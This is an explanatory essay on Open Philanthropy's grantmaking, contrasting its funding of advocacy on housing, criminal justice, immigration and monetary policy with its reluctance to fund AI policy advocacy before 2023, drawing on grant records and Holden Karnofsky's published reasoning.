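# Why Open Philanthropy funded policy advocacy on housing, criminal justice, immigration and the economy, but held back on AI before 2023

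## Open Philanthropy and the question its grants raise

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, is an American grantmaking organisation. It is the largest funder in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out how a given amount of money or time can do the most good. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By November 2025, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025).

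From 2014 Open Philanthropy spent part of that money supporting people who were trying to change American policy on housing (chiefly the zoning rules that limit building), criminal justice, immigration and monetary policy. In 2016 it made the risks of advanced AI a priority too. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, thought the stakes there were qualitatively higher than in any of its US policy work. But in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* he judged that regulating AI at that point would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive". Until 2023 the organisation's AI money went mostly to research, training and advice. Why did Open Philanthropy pay for campaigns in four fields but advise against them in AI, where it saw more at stake?

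### What makes a cause worth funding

The organisation grew out of GiveWell, which Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them. GiveWell Labs, a side project with Good Ventures, began in 2012 and looked for good giving opportunities where such evidence did not exist. Open Philanthropy said it took its name in August 2014, and it became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

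Open Philanthropy chose causes by three tests. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little others, especially other philanthropists, already do about it. Tractability is how much additional money can help. In May 2014, Karnofsky adapted these tests to politics in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*. Importance became the benefit of a small, medium or large victory, tractability became the chance of winning one, and neglectedness, which he discussed as "crowdedness," became how much advocacy already pushed the same way. He did not think he could measure any of these finely. He trusted himself to do little more than tell an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important or an unimportant one. So he looked for causes that clearly stood out on one test and did acceptably well on the other two.

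The four fields qualified on different grounds. In *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, Karnofsky considered criminal justice tractable because prisons were unusually full, crime was falling, states were short of money, and some conservatives had begun to want fewer people in prison. Immigration and macroeconomic policy stood out for their importance. He cited academic estimates that enough extra migration could create value on the order of half of world GDP, but conceded that the political obstacles might be extremely strong. Zoning stood out because almost nobody was working on it, though in 2014 he still ranked it below the other three.

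His colleague Alexander Berger applied the same tests to global catastrophic risks in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*. These are events, such as an engineered pandemic, that could alter humanity's long-run course. Berger rated them high on importance and neglect and low on tractability. Such events are rare, nobody has much practice preventing them, and a funder would struggle to know whether its money made any difference.

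Open Philanthropy practised what it called hits-based giving, so a low chance of success did not disqualify a cause. In a 2017 talk (transcript in GiveWell, 2017), Karnofsky compared this approach to venture capital, in which a funder makes ten bets without knowing which will succeed, accepts that nine may achieve nothing, and counts on the tenth to make up for the rest. On this reasoning, a $1 million grant with a one in ten chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is worth as much as one that is certain to prevent 500. His historical models were the Rockefeller Foundation's farm research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the contraceptive pill.

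Policy work suits this way of giving because governments are so much larger than foundations. The US government alone spent more on global health aid than nearly all foundations and non-governmental organisations together. Karnofsky reasoned in *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* in 2013 that even a slight shift in public spending could justify a large private outlay. Influence also looked cheap. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, he put all American lobbying at about $3 billion a year, a tenth of what the National Institutes of Health spent on research. He also calculated that if the roughly $700 million the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation had spent against tobacco lowered the number of smokers by 10 million, a figure in the middle of the foundation's own range, it had spent $70 for each. He had not checked the foundation's figures. The political scientists he asked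 could not point him to any study that looked across a large number of such efforts, including failures, so Open Philanthropy went into politics knowing of some celebrated successes but not how often such efforts failed.

### How an American foundation pays for advocacy

US tax law sets different rules for non-profit groups depending on which section of the code exempts them. Donors to a charity under section 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The charity may lobby, which in law means pressing for or against particular legislation, but only as a limited part of its work. It may not take sides in elections. A "social welfare" group under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose, but its donors get no deduction. Campaigns often run one group of each kind.

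Private foundations face a tighter rule than other charities, and owe a penalty tax if they lobby or earmark a grant for lobbying. They usually support charities that lobby by giving them unrestricted grants, which is allowed if the recipient is a public charity and it alone decides how to spend the money. Much political work also falls outside the legal definition of lobbying, including independent research, most community organising, and pressure on an agency or a central bank when no bill is at issue.

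Lawsuits fall outside it too. In *The Role of Philanthropic Funding in Politics*, Karnofsky (2013) wrote that a lawsuit can draw press attention, change the law through a judgment, and give a group leverage in negotiations with the officials who write the rules. His survey of methods also covered think tanks, membership groups, media work, and long-lived networks such as the Federalist Society, the association of conservative lawyers. He thought lobbying was more accurately described as a "legislative subsidy", in which lobbyists supply expertise and arguments to lawmakers who already share their aims, than as the popular picture of donors trading contributions for votes.

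The legal limits mattered less to Open Philanthropy than to an old endowed foundation. Karnofsky noted in 2013 that most of the donors he was writing for could structure their giving as they pleased, and by 2018 the organisation was a limited liability company, which is not bound by a charity's restrictions. In any case, tax law treats lobbying about apartment buildings and lobbying about AI the same way, so it does not explain why Open Philanthropy held back on AI.

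### Two portfolios, two standards

The organisation's early structure separated the two kinds of work. In October 2014, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) described a search for causes in two categories, US policy and global catastrophic risks. Shayna Strom, the new Director of U.S. Policy, had come from the White House to investigate immigration and criminal justice in depth. Among global catastrophic risks, the leading candidates were biosecurity and geoengineering, while AI was still under investigation.

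In January 2018 Open Philanthropy set out a plan to divide its capital according to different values, into "buckets" that each had its own measure of success. It would judge grants from a "long-termist" bucket by whether they improved civilisation's long-run prospects, and grants from "near-termist" buckets by the good that somebody could in principle observe within about fifty years. Karnofsky expected the long-termist work to receive at least half of the money. He also proposed spending at least $50 million a year on policy causes, because a standing programme would let the organisation keep skilled staff, gain experience with political grants and notice good opportunities. Some of the policy spending therefore had a purpose besides its expected effect on policy, which matters when comparing it with the spending on AI.

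By June 2021 the split extended to the organisation's leadership. Karnofsky announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that he would share the role of chief executive with Berger. Berger took "global health and wellbeing", which included criminal justice reform. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and other longtermist work, which treats the long-run future as a leading moral priority. Berger's side gave more weight to evidence, precedent and track record, and expected recognisable results within about ten years, though it still funded long shots such as policy advocacy. On Karnofsky's side, some key premises might not become clear for decades. Berger, whose first job at Open Philanthropy had been to lead its policy philanthropy, became sole chief executive in July 2023 (Karnofsky 2023). Karnofsky left in April 2024 and, according to the encyclopedia article *Holden Karnofsky*, joined the AI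 company Anthropic in 2025.

The two teams' different standards of evidence may well have sharpened the contrast between AI and the other fields later on, but they cannot have started it. Karnofsky wrote his warning about AI regulation in 2016, five years before the organisation had two chief executives, and in 2017 he and Tuna still gave final approval to grants in every field. They were approving grants for campaigns on prisons while the organisation's stated view was that AI was not ready for regulation.

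### Three reasons not to ask

People who explain the contrast tend to conflate three largely unrelated claims: that government cannot be influenced, that nobody knows what to ask it for, and that asking could do harm.

A rough formula helps to distinguish them. Let *p* be the probability that a campaign changes policy and *V* the value of the change. The campaign's expected net benefit is *p* × *V*, minus its cost and any damage done by the campaigning itself. Someone who thinks government will not move believes that *p* is close to zero. Someone who does not know what to ask for cannot estimate *V*, and may not know whether it is positive or negative. Someone who fears harm believes that *V* is negative, or that the damage from campaigning would outweigh it. Hits-based giving addresses only the problem of a small *p*. If *V* is negative, a better chance of success makes the grant worse.

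Open Philanthropy never held the general view that government cannot be influenced. Karnofsky concluded in 2013 that the link between money and policy was complex but strong. He was also drawn to the advice of Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, who study American politics, that a funder should not dwell on whether a change looks feasible today. In *How to Approach Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2013) reported their case for spending a decade or more building up like-minded groups, so that they are ready when an opening comes, since openings are hard to foresee. A funder that reasons this way, and that took on immigration knowing the obstacles, needs another reason to stay out of AI policy. One could still make the narrower claim that in 2016 no legislator would have listened to anyone about a technology that might be decades away.

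Not knowing what to ask for is a separate difficulty, and here housing and AI do look different. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalled that many academics in the early and mid-2010s already believed that zoning pushed up home prices, but almost no organisers or advocates were telling politicians so. The early AI grants, by contrast, faced a shortage of talent and of "strategic clarity" about which changes were worth pursuing. This account is hindsight, and Berger made the first housing grants and admits that he was at first sceptical of the AI work. The contrast is also less clear when all four fields are considered. In 2014 Karnofsky expected the macroeconomic programme to generate information and new ideas and to stay out of partisan battles, much the role he later had in mind for work on AI policy.

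Karnofsky was worried about the harm policy work could do before the AI programme existed. He warned in 2013 that ideology can blind a funder on a contested issue, so that even a "success" leaves people worse off, and that a group he strengthened might disagree with him by the time it had power. He decided that policy work was worth these risks because he thought some causes lack defenders for structural reasons. Would-be immigrants, for example, have no vote. He named more specific dangers for AI. Early rules might slow down useful and mostly harmless systems, or drive research underground or abroad. Publicity about the risks might bring on such rules and turn AI researchers against the whole subject. That last danger comes from campaigning itself, so it would remain even if everybody agreed on the right law.

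Each claim also implies a different course of action. A funder who finds that government won't listen can build up allies and wait, one who lacks a good proposal should pay for research, and one who expects harm should keep quiet and might even pay for arguments against regulation. Karnofsky said in 2016 that he would consider supporting analysts who only made the case against regulation.

No single kind of evidence can establish which of these reasons motivated Open Philanthropy. Statements published at the time give the reasons that staff were willing to defend in public. Gra​nt records show what Open Philanthropy funded, but not how much of a general support grant paid for lobbying. A grant also need not reflect the leaders' opinion, since in 2017 each programme officer could spend about a tenth of a portfolio on grants that Karnofsky and Tuna did not find convincing. Expected-value estimates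 can show whether a stated reason was strong enough to justify the decision. Studies of results help in judging whether a decision was sound, but reveal little about motive, since most of them came after the grants were made. Surveys and recollections include doubts that nobody published, but are subject to faulty memory and hindsight. A comparison across programmes can weaken an explanation if Open Philanthropy funded another field despite the same obstacle. The change after 2023 shows what the funder did once circumstances changed, but public attention, the technology and the organisation's leadership all changed at about the same time.

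## The funder's records on housing, criminal justice, immigration and monetary policy

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for many of its grants in these fields. Some pages are reviews of several thousand words that include risks and predictions, while others, especially later ones, are two or three sentences long. Staff at the grantee usually read the page before it was published, which probably discouraged bluntness. The organisers of a campaign aimed at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also asked Open Philanthropy to keep their list of possible activities confidential, because publishing it might make the activities less effective (Open Philanthropy 2015).

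Criminal justice received more than $130 million in six years, about twice what housing, immigration and monetary policy together received over longer periods. Each year from 2018 to 2021, Open Philanthropy planned only a "relatively low level" of work in its smaller fields, according to *Understanding Open Philanthropy's work on migration policy*, a review on Open Borders, a website that argues for freer migration.

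### Housing

Before making any housing grants, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote a cause report, a short study of whether a problem deserved more of their attention. In Coefficient Giving's *Land Use Reform*, they argued that local laws stop builders from putting up dense housing in the cities where wages are highest. The resulting high prices move wealth from renters to landowners and lead people who would have earned more in San Francisco or New York to settle somewhere cheaper.

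The staff's main evidence came from the economists Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and Raven Saks, who compared home prices with the cost of land and construction. The gap suggested that regulation raised prices by 53% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles, 22% in Washington, 19% in Boston and 12% in New York, and by almost nothing in most other places. The staff applied these percentages to rents and estimated that tenants paid about $30 billion a year extra. Landlords receive that money, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole. The staff roughly guessed that the loss to society, from homes that were never built, was about $100 billion in total. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti estimated a much larger loss of more than $2 trillion in output every year. The staff treated that figure as an upper limit, because most American workers would have to move to a handful of cities for the country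 to gain that much.

The staff were less sure of the remedy. Cities could permit more building, or adopt a "zoning budget", a target for total growth that requires a restriction in one neighbourhood to be offset in another. States could also take some of these decisions away from cities. The staff had no strong sense of which change would help most. They also did not know whether to pay for local groups, a campaign to shift power to the states, or conferences and think-tank work that might produce some agreement.

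The cause report supports Berger's later recollection that experts already understood the housing problem. But when Open Philanthropy chose the cause, it hadn't settled on a bill or even a level of government. So if AI policy lacked something that housing had, it was something more basic than a draft bill.

Housing reform looked winnable. Opponents could be fierce in their own neighbourhoods but had little organisation elsewhere. Writers on the left and the right favoured reform, and developers, construction workers and public-employee unions stood to gain from growing cities. Advocates wouldn't have to win everywhere, since a few metropolitan areas accounted for most of the harm from building restrictions. The main reason for doubt was that homeowners who block new building may be protecting their largest investment, in which case argument alone wouldn't persuade them.

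Open Philanthropy started small on housing, with $97,865 in September 2015 for the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, to work on what was limiting housing supply in the capital region. It soon moved on to advocates. It counts itself among the early supporters of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, whose members press for more building where they live, and it funded groups in Seattle and Washington, among others. Greater Greater Washington got $450,000 over two years in December 2021, partly to expand into Maryland, according to Longterm Wiki's *Greater Greater Washington*, which copies the funder's grant text. Conferences, which the cause report had suggested as a way to build agreement, cost much less. Good Ventures lists $75,000 in September 2023 for AURA, a group in Austin, towards the 2024 meeting of YIMBYtown, the movement's regular conference.

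The largest commitment was to California YIMBY. In April 2018, Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 to help the new statewide group hire staff for organising, communications and data work. Its founders were advocates Open Philanthropy had funded before. In 2017, they had sponsored a successful bill to strengthen the state's Housing Accountability Act, which limits cities' power to reject housing.

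Open Philanthropy's staff favoured working at state level partly because far more homes were at stake. Cities like Palo Alto and Cupertino were each approving 100 to 200 homes a year, against roughly 100,000 across the state. In *California YIMBY*, a 2019 grant page, the staff reasoned that a campaign in one such city would have to be 500 to 1,000 times easier than a statewide one to produce as many homes. They had also learned from the criminal justice programme that advocates in state capitals could win without enormous budgets. There was fairly wide agreement that California needed millions more homes, and the staff valued each new one near the coast at a few hundred thousand dollars, so even a tiny increase in the chance of those homes being built would justify the grant. They still called the 2018 grant "unusually risky", in part because new organisations often struggle to hire well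 and grow.

Grants to California YIMBY grew quickly after the first $500,000. The group received $350,000 in August 2018 to complete a matching offer and $2 million over two years in April 2019. Open Philanthropy recommended another $2.6 million over two years in June 2021 and later added $3 million over two years. With a further $200,000 to explore a ballot initiative, the group's grants total $8.65 million, about a third of everything Open Philanthropy spent on housing. The April 2018 and April 2019 grants came from a 501(c)(4) group.

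The programme also paid for litigation, because cities may not obey a state law once it passes. YIMBY Law sues cities that reject housing that state law entitles a developer to build. It was a grantee by 2020, and Good Ventures lists $500,000 for it in June 2022 and $180,000 in June 2024. In 2023, CalHDF, which also enforces California's housing laws, received $440,000, and the Fair Share Housing Center received $185,000 for legal work in New Jersey. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had made more than 50 housing grants worth over $24 million in total. It sorted them into campaigns for legislation, legal work to put laws into effect, and research and data.

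### Criminal justice

Open Philanthropy chose criminal justice partly because the politics looked promising at the time, and partly because the staff thought they could learn how advocacy works from a cause where laws were changing fast in many states. Coefficient Giving's *Criminal Justice Reform*, a study from May 2014, noted that more than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007. The staff knew of no equally important policy cause with such a record.

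The United States locked up about 2.2 million people, 707 of every 100,000 residents, a rate that only the Seychelles exceeded. The staff suspected that many of these people posed little risk and served sentences too long to deter anyone. At first they were drawn to technical remedies. They liked the work of Mark Kleiman, a researcher who preferred "swift and certain" punishments to harsh ones. In one such programme in Hawaii, people on probation took frequent random drug tests, and anyone who failed went to jail at once, but only for a few days. The staff also saw promise in tracking offenders by GPS so that fewer had to be in prison. They thought that cutting the prison population by about 10% without reducing public safety was a reasonable early goal.

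The programme changed after Chloe Cockburn arrived to run it in August 2015. Cockburn's plan, approved in spring 2016 and last updated in December 2019 as Open Philanthropy's *criminal justice reform strategy*, described mass incarceration as "primarily a political problem that will require political solutions." More than 90% of American prisoners are in state facilities, so most of the work would happen in states and counties. Cockburn thought that cutting a state's incarceration by 25% over ten years would be a good result for even the best package of state laws. Larger cuts would require changing what the public was willing to tolerate, so Cockburn wanted to organise the people with most at stake, including former prisoners, crime victims and their families.

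Cockburn's team had views about which laws to change, such as mandatory minimum sentences and bail rules, but it usually gave general support and let the grantee choose. Conditions shift during a campaign, and naming a single target too clearly warns the other side. The team had also seen officials who lost one form of enforcement switch to another, leaving as many people incarcerated as before. It therefore thought the quality of the campaign and the organising usually mattered more than the particular policy. It planned no major spending on research by academics or think tanks, which other funders already supported.

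The team had doubts about particular reforms, too. In 2014 Open Philanthropy's staff liked electronic monitoring, but by 2019 Cockburn's team was warning that a rush to change bail rules could put huge numbers of people who didn't belong in the system under demeaning and costly surveillance. The programme could absorb a reversal like that because it measured success by how far incarceration fell, which didn't depend on any one law. Cockburn's team thought it very likely that a well-designed reform could reduce incarceration without making anyone less safe. Critics could dispute that judgment, but it gave grantees a reason to push for less incarceration.

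The Alliance for Safety and Justice, a group that helps advocates in several states, was one of the largest grantees. In *Supporting the Launch of the Alliance for Safety and Justice* (2016), Helen Toner, then on Open Philanthropy's staff, announced $1.75 million to start it. Its founders had built a similar organisation in California, whose sister group ran the campaign for Proposition 47, a ballot measure that turned several low-level felonies into misdemeanours. In the measure's first year, the state's prisons and jails held an estimated 13,000 fewer people. Toner compared the plan to Freedom to Marry, which had concentrated money and expertise on state groups working for same-sex marriage.

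Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Alliance with $4 million in April 2017, calling it exceptionally effective. It gave another $3 million in November 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alliance for Safety and Justice*, and recommended $10 million in December 2019. The Alliance's 501(c)(4) arm received separate funding, including $250,000 that Cari Tuna gave personally at the launch. Open Philanthropy's *Alliance for Safety and Justice Action Fund* lists $1 million more in April 2017, and Open Philanthropy recommended another grant of $2 million for lobbying and work on bills and ballot measures.

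Prosecutors were the other priority. Cockburn found John Pfaff's research persuasive. Pfaff attributed most of the growth in prison numbers to prosecutors, who had gone from charging about two-thirds of cases as misdemeanours to about two-thirds as felonies. Most local prosecutors in the United States are elected, but many run unopposed and the public pays little attention to how they use their power. Open Philanthropy's *Accountable Justice Project* describes a $350,000 grant in April 2016 for researchers to document prosecutors' misconduct and bring it to reporters. The model was a Louisiana parish where the district attorney had given up running for re-election after heavy press coverage of his remarks on the death penalty. The staff hoped more coverage would help new prosecutors get elected.

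Some of the money went directly into elections. Open Philanthropy recommended that Tuna personally give $200,000 to the political action committee of Color Of Change, a racial justice group, to reach voters before important district attorney races. It also recommended that she give $45,000 to build support for a reform candidate in Los Angeles County, which jails more people than any other US county. The tax rules would explain why Tuna made these gifts with her own money.

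Other grants went to organising around the same offices. Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 for LA Voice, a faith-based group that mobilised voters in Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Open Philanthropy put $50,000 towards helping a newly elected prosecutor carry out reforms, and in Chicago it paid organisers to prepare for electing and re-electing similar prosecutors. None of these sums is large beside the programme's total, but the grants show that Open Philanthropy was willing to enter openly contested politics with its main donor's name attached. A general distaste for political fights therefore can't have kept it away from AI legislation.

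The programme also supported work at some groups on the right, including the American Conservative Union Foundation. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, the programme made hundreds of grants totalling more than $130 million over six years before Cockburn's team left to set up a separate fund called Just Impact.

### Immigration

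Hundreds of millions of people would like to move to another country but can't legally. Open Philanthropy's *Immigration Policy* describes the possible gains to them as massive, especially for people moving from poorer countries to richer ones. The staff valued lives equally wherever people were born, so the benefit to migrants could justify a grant even if it did little for Americans. But the programme was small, with 25 grants worth just over $15 million.

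Little of the immigration money went to the kind of campaigning Open Philanthropy funded in housing and criminal justice. Open Borders identified two grantees with continuing support. One was the migration programme at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, which received $600,000 a year from March 2017, though Open Philanthropy later planned to reduce that to $200,000. The other was the International Refugee Assistance Project, which gives refugees legal help and advocates on their behalf, at $500,000 a year. Open Philanthropy's staff had first assumed that refugee work already had plenty of donors, but they became more interested when they learned how little foundations were spending on advocacy for resettlement.

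Open Philanthropy made several grants to help people move under the existing rules. It paid two organisations to help Haitians get H-2A visas for seasonal farm work in the United States. In 2019 it helped start Labor Mobility Partnerships, which works to widen legal routes for foreign workers. In 2020 it gave Mercy Corps $1 million to support seasonal migration within Nigeria, where lack of money and information was more of an obstacle than the law. The programme's grants totalled $3.7 million that year, the most in any year up to 2021.

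The grant to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, best shows how Open Philanthropy thought about an unresponsive government. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 over two years for Niskanen's immigration work, renewing a 2015 grant. Donald Trump was president, and the staff expected no significant federal progress on immigration for the next few years. They gave the money mainly so that Niskanen could keep building relationships and developing ideas "in advance of any future opportunities for progress."

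Teles and Schmitt had recommended this patient approach. It also means that a hostile Congress wasn't enough to deter Open Philanthropy. But Niskanen is a think tank, and paying one to prepare for a better moment is much closer to what Open Philanthropy later did in AI than to funding the Proposition 47 campaign or California YIMBY. In a comparison of "advocacy" in the four fields with "research" in AI, most of the immigration money belongs nearer the research end.

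### Monetary policy

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, must by law promote maximum employment and stable prices. When it lowers interest rates, companies tend to hire more, but prices may rise faster. Officials who worry more about unemployment are called doves, and those who worry more about inflation are called hawks. In Coefficient Giving's *Macroeconomic Policy* (2014), Open Philanthropy's staff estimated that the recession after the 2008 financial crisis had cost the American economy about $10 trillion in lost output, and the rest of the world about the same amount. If two such recessions struck each century, the average worldwide cost would be about $400 billion a year.

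Several people told the staff that most outside pressure on the Fed came from hawks, and that few groups spoke up for the unemployed. The staff saw a gap for a funder to fill, but also a risk that progressive groups would keep demanding low interest rates when it was time for the Fed to raise them.

The Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive organising group, was planning the sort of campaign Open Philanthropy's staff had in mind, which became known as Fed Up. Good Ventures' *Center for Popular Democracy* dates the first grant, of $100,000, to August 2014. Open Philanthropy described itself as unusually uncertain about the grant. Its staff thought it more likely than not that a slightly more dovish Fed would be better, but they weren't very confident. Their case depended on the economy still having room to grow without much inflation, and on outside pressure leaning towards the hawks.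 They wrote that if either changed, pushing the Fed further would be hard to defend. They regarded the grant as a test of whether the field had good opportunities that no one else was funding.

In February 2015 Open Philanthropy followed up with $750,000, about three-quarters of what the campaign expected to raise that year. Roughly half the budget would go to partner organisations around the country and most of the rest to national staff. Protesters had already gone to the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and activists had met its chair, Janet Yellen, in Washington. The campaign wanted rates to stay low until wages rose, and it wanted the Fed's twelve regional banks to choose their presidents more openly.

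Berger, who led the research, set out the argument for low rates. Three studies of life satisfaction, mainly in Europe, had found that an extra percentage point of unemployment did between 1.7 and 5 times as much harm as an extra point of inflation. Inflation was below the Fed's target of 2%. Keeping rates low for too long would also be easier to correct than raising them too soon, because the Fed could raise rates later but might not have enough room to cut them if the economy faltered. Berger acknowledged that officials with far more expertise disagreed. Much of the academic work on inflation rested on models he didn't know well, and he gave that work little weight.

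Open Philanthropy's "best guess" was that the campaign was "unlikely to have an impact on the Fed's monetary policy", but that it had a "slim chance of making a very large impact, which justifies the investment." Around 1980, when interest rates were very high, protesters had mailed the Fed keys to represent homes that no one could afford to build, with no visible effect. The best opportunity in 2015 was the retirement of the presidents of the Dallas and Philadelphia Federal Reserve Banks, because a campaign might have some influence on how the banks replaced them. The staff hadn't done a formal cost-effectiveness analysis, but they thought that even a chance below 0.1% of prompting a decision as important as the Fed's biggest of recent decades could be worth the money.

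This is a clear example of hits-based giving, but the staff also considered how the grant could do harm. The campaign could expose the Fed to more populist pressure or provoke a stronger campaign on the other side. They thought the most important risk might be that the campaign would succeed and turn out to be wrong.

The staff answered that last worry by arguing that a campaign is more likely to succeed when it is right, so more advocacy on one side should do more good than harm even if nobody can be sure which direction is better. If this held everywhere, it would justify campaigns on many questions that experts can't settle, including some in AI. But it depends on officials who are good at telling strong arguments from weak ones. The Fed has hundreds of economists, and a legislature under pressure from voters may be a worse judge. The staff's own complaint about the hawks also weakens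 the argument. If lopsided pressure had pushed the Fed towards the wrong policy, a campaign can succeed without being right.

A better defence was that any mistake would probably be small. In 2014 the staff saw no chance that the campaign would move policy outside the range Fed officials were already considering, and counted that in the campaign's favour.

The next grant, awarded in December 2015, was larger. It eventually totaled $1,429,000, including $429,000 to match money from other donors, according to Good Ventures. By then Fed Up had met 10 of the 12 regional Fed presidents and drawn more press than Open Philanthropy had expected. The staff still thought it unlikely to affect interest rates. They also foresaw that Fed Up might one day demand lower rates than they thought right, and wrote that "this risk is acceptable." In October 2016 Open Philanthropy added $31,500 for the group's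 501(c)(4) arm, mainly for lobbying. It renewed its support with $1.1 million in February 2017, according to its *Center for Popular Democracy*.

By February 2018, part of the original case had weakened. Jobs were easier to find, and Open Philanthropy's staff had become "less confident about the appropriate short term stance of monetary policy." Open Philanthropy still renewed its funding for Fed Up, with $1.2 million, because the staff wanted the campaign to last through the next recession, when its advocacy might be especially useful and they would have a better chance of judging whether it worked. For the same reasons, Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for the 501(c)(4) arm, which expected to spend most of it on lobbying.

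The renewal shows that Open Philanthropy's staff were at least willing to fund a campaign whose immediate demand they no longer clearly shared. It doesn't prove that they would fund advocacy without knowing whether it was pushing the right way, because their new doubt was about interest rates in 2018, and they still thought the Fed would need stronger advocates for employment in a slump. Much of the grant was meant to keep a useful organisation alive until then, but some of it was for lobbying in the meantime. In AI, by contrast, Karnofsky had treated the risk of pushing for the wrong thing as a reason to hold back.

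Support shrank after that. In 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $600,000 over two years and repeated its earlier statement that it was less confident. In 2020 it gave $465,000. The main organisation had received about $5.6 million for Fed Up since 2014, not counting a final exit grant.

The rest of the programme included a good deal of research. Longterm Wiki's *Economic Policy Institute* lists $700,000 over two years from 2018 for that think tank to study unemployment, wages and inflation, and Open Philanthropy's *Peterson Institute for International Economics* lists $400,000 for research in January 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy* lists 39 grants totalling more than $26 million. The programme focused on the United States from 2014 to 2021 and then on Europe, so some of that money went to work unrelated to the Fed.

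### The four fields compared

The totals below cover different periods. The housing total runs to 2025, the criminal justice total stops when that team became independent, and the monetary policy total includes the later European grants.

| Field | Problem as Open Philanthropy saw it | Total | Main grantees | Main kinds of work | Stated reason to fund it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | Local rules block dense building in high-wage cities | Over $24 million, more than 50 grants | California YIMBY: $500,000 in April 2018, $2 million in 2019, $2.6 million in 2021, later $3 million. YIMBY Law: $500,000 in 2022 | State lobbying and organising, lawsuits, research | Few advocates, weakly organised opponents, and large gains from a single state law |
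| Criminal justice | Too many people in prison and jail, for too long | Over $130 million, hundreds of grants | Alliance for Safety and Justice: $1.75 million in 2016, $4 million in 2017, $3 million in 2018, $10 million in 2019 | Organising, lobbying, ballot measures, prosecutor elections, media work | A favourable political moment, and a need for lasting political pressure |
| Immigration | Laws stop people from moving to countries where they would be far better off | Over $15 million, 25 grants | Center for Global Development: $600,000 a year from 2017. International Refugee Assistance Project: $500,000 a year. Niskanen Center: $400,000 in 2018 | Think-tank research, legal help, visa and migration projects | Very large gains to migrants, and readiness for a later opening |
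| Monetary policy | Recessions are costly, and few outside groups press the Fed on unemployment | Over $26 million, 39 grants | Fed Up: $100,000 in 2014, $750,000 in February 2015, $1.43 million in December 2015, $1.1 million in 2017, $1.2 million in 2018 | Protests, meetings with officials, some lobbying, research | A small chance of a very large benefit |

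## The funder's records on AI policy, 2015 to 2022

Open Philanthropy began its work on AI, as it had on housing and prisons, with a cause report. In the 2015 report, staff described two dangers from systems that might one day match people at most intellectual work. People could lose control of such a system if its goals conflicted with theirs, or a government or another group could use one as a weapon or a means of social control. For example, nuclear deterrence could become less stable if one country expected another to automate its military strategy. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks from advanced AI.

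A risk like that is a matter for governments, but the staff thought both the risks and the possible policies were poorly understood, and wrote that "advocating for regulation would be premature."

One of their examples, from when the subject was still at an early stage, was a request from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that was distributing $10 million from Elon Musk for research. It had asked scholars to propose centres for the study of AI policy. The scholars were to work out whether policies should be global, national or internal to an organisation, whether they should be mandatory, and whether they should apply to software, hardware, projects or people. They would also have to decide how to tell a good policy from a bad one, and forecast how AI would develop under each policy. Open Philanthropy's staff knew that housing law should let people build more homes, but they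 had no comparable goal for AI policy.

The staff also asked whether supporting research on AI risk could itself lead to bad regulation. They guessed that it was more likely to prevent it, for three reasons. Careful study would make governments more likely to regulate only where they needed to. Governments might regulate AI eventually anyway, and study could improve the rules. And if computer scientists seemed to be taking the risks seriously, other people might see less need for rules. The staff offered no evidence for these guesses, but they clearly counted lower demand for regulation as a benefit of the work, at least for the time being. Their questions for later included whether policy research or advocacy could reduce the risk of misuse.

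### The case against early rules in 2016

By May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, but he thought existing systems posed few risks and did a lot of good. He expected rules written in 2016 to hold back useful work or push it out of reach, because they would have applied to those existing systems.

Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for calling regulation premature. The staff had said in 2015 that the policy options were poorly understood, and Karnofsky added that the dangerous systems didn't exist yet. More research could remove the staff's objection, but Karnofsky's would stop applying only as AI became more powerful, and he named no event or level of capability at which that would happen. He did want policy experts to imagine different ways AI could develop, decide how governments and companies should respond to each, and look for signs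 that one was becoming more likely.

Karnofsky worried even about funding people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, because they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible to the subject. Journalists might then exaggerate the danger, and officials might respond to the exaggeration. He believed that efforts to publicise AI risk had already contributed to inaccurate coverage, and he regarded premature regulation as "already a live risk." He still concluded that having credible analysts in the debate was better than silence, even if all they did was argue against regulation.

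Karnofsky's fear of alienating AI researchers makes more sense given what he wanted from them. Much of the 2016 plan was technical work, such as designing systems that learn what people value or that don't cheat on the measure used to reward them. Most of this work required people trained in machine learning, and few of them were doing it. Karnofsky wanted leading researchers to take charge of the problem, and Open Philanthropy had joined the Future of Life Institute's grant competition only because an expert panel would choose the winners. If researchers came to see talk of AI risk as a prelude to regulation they opposed, Open Philanthropy could lose the people its programme depended on. Nobody could have built a field of AI safety research over these researchers' objections in the way that housing advocates can win a vote over those of homeowners.

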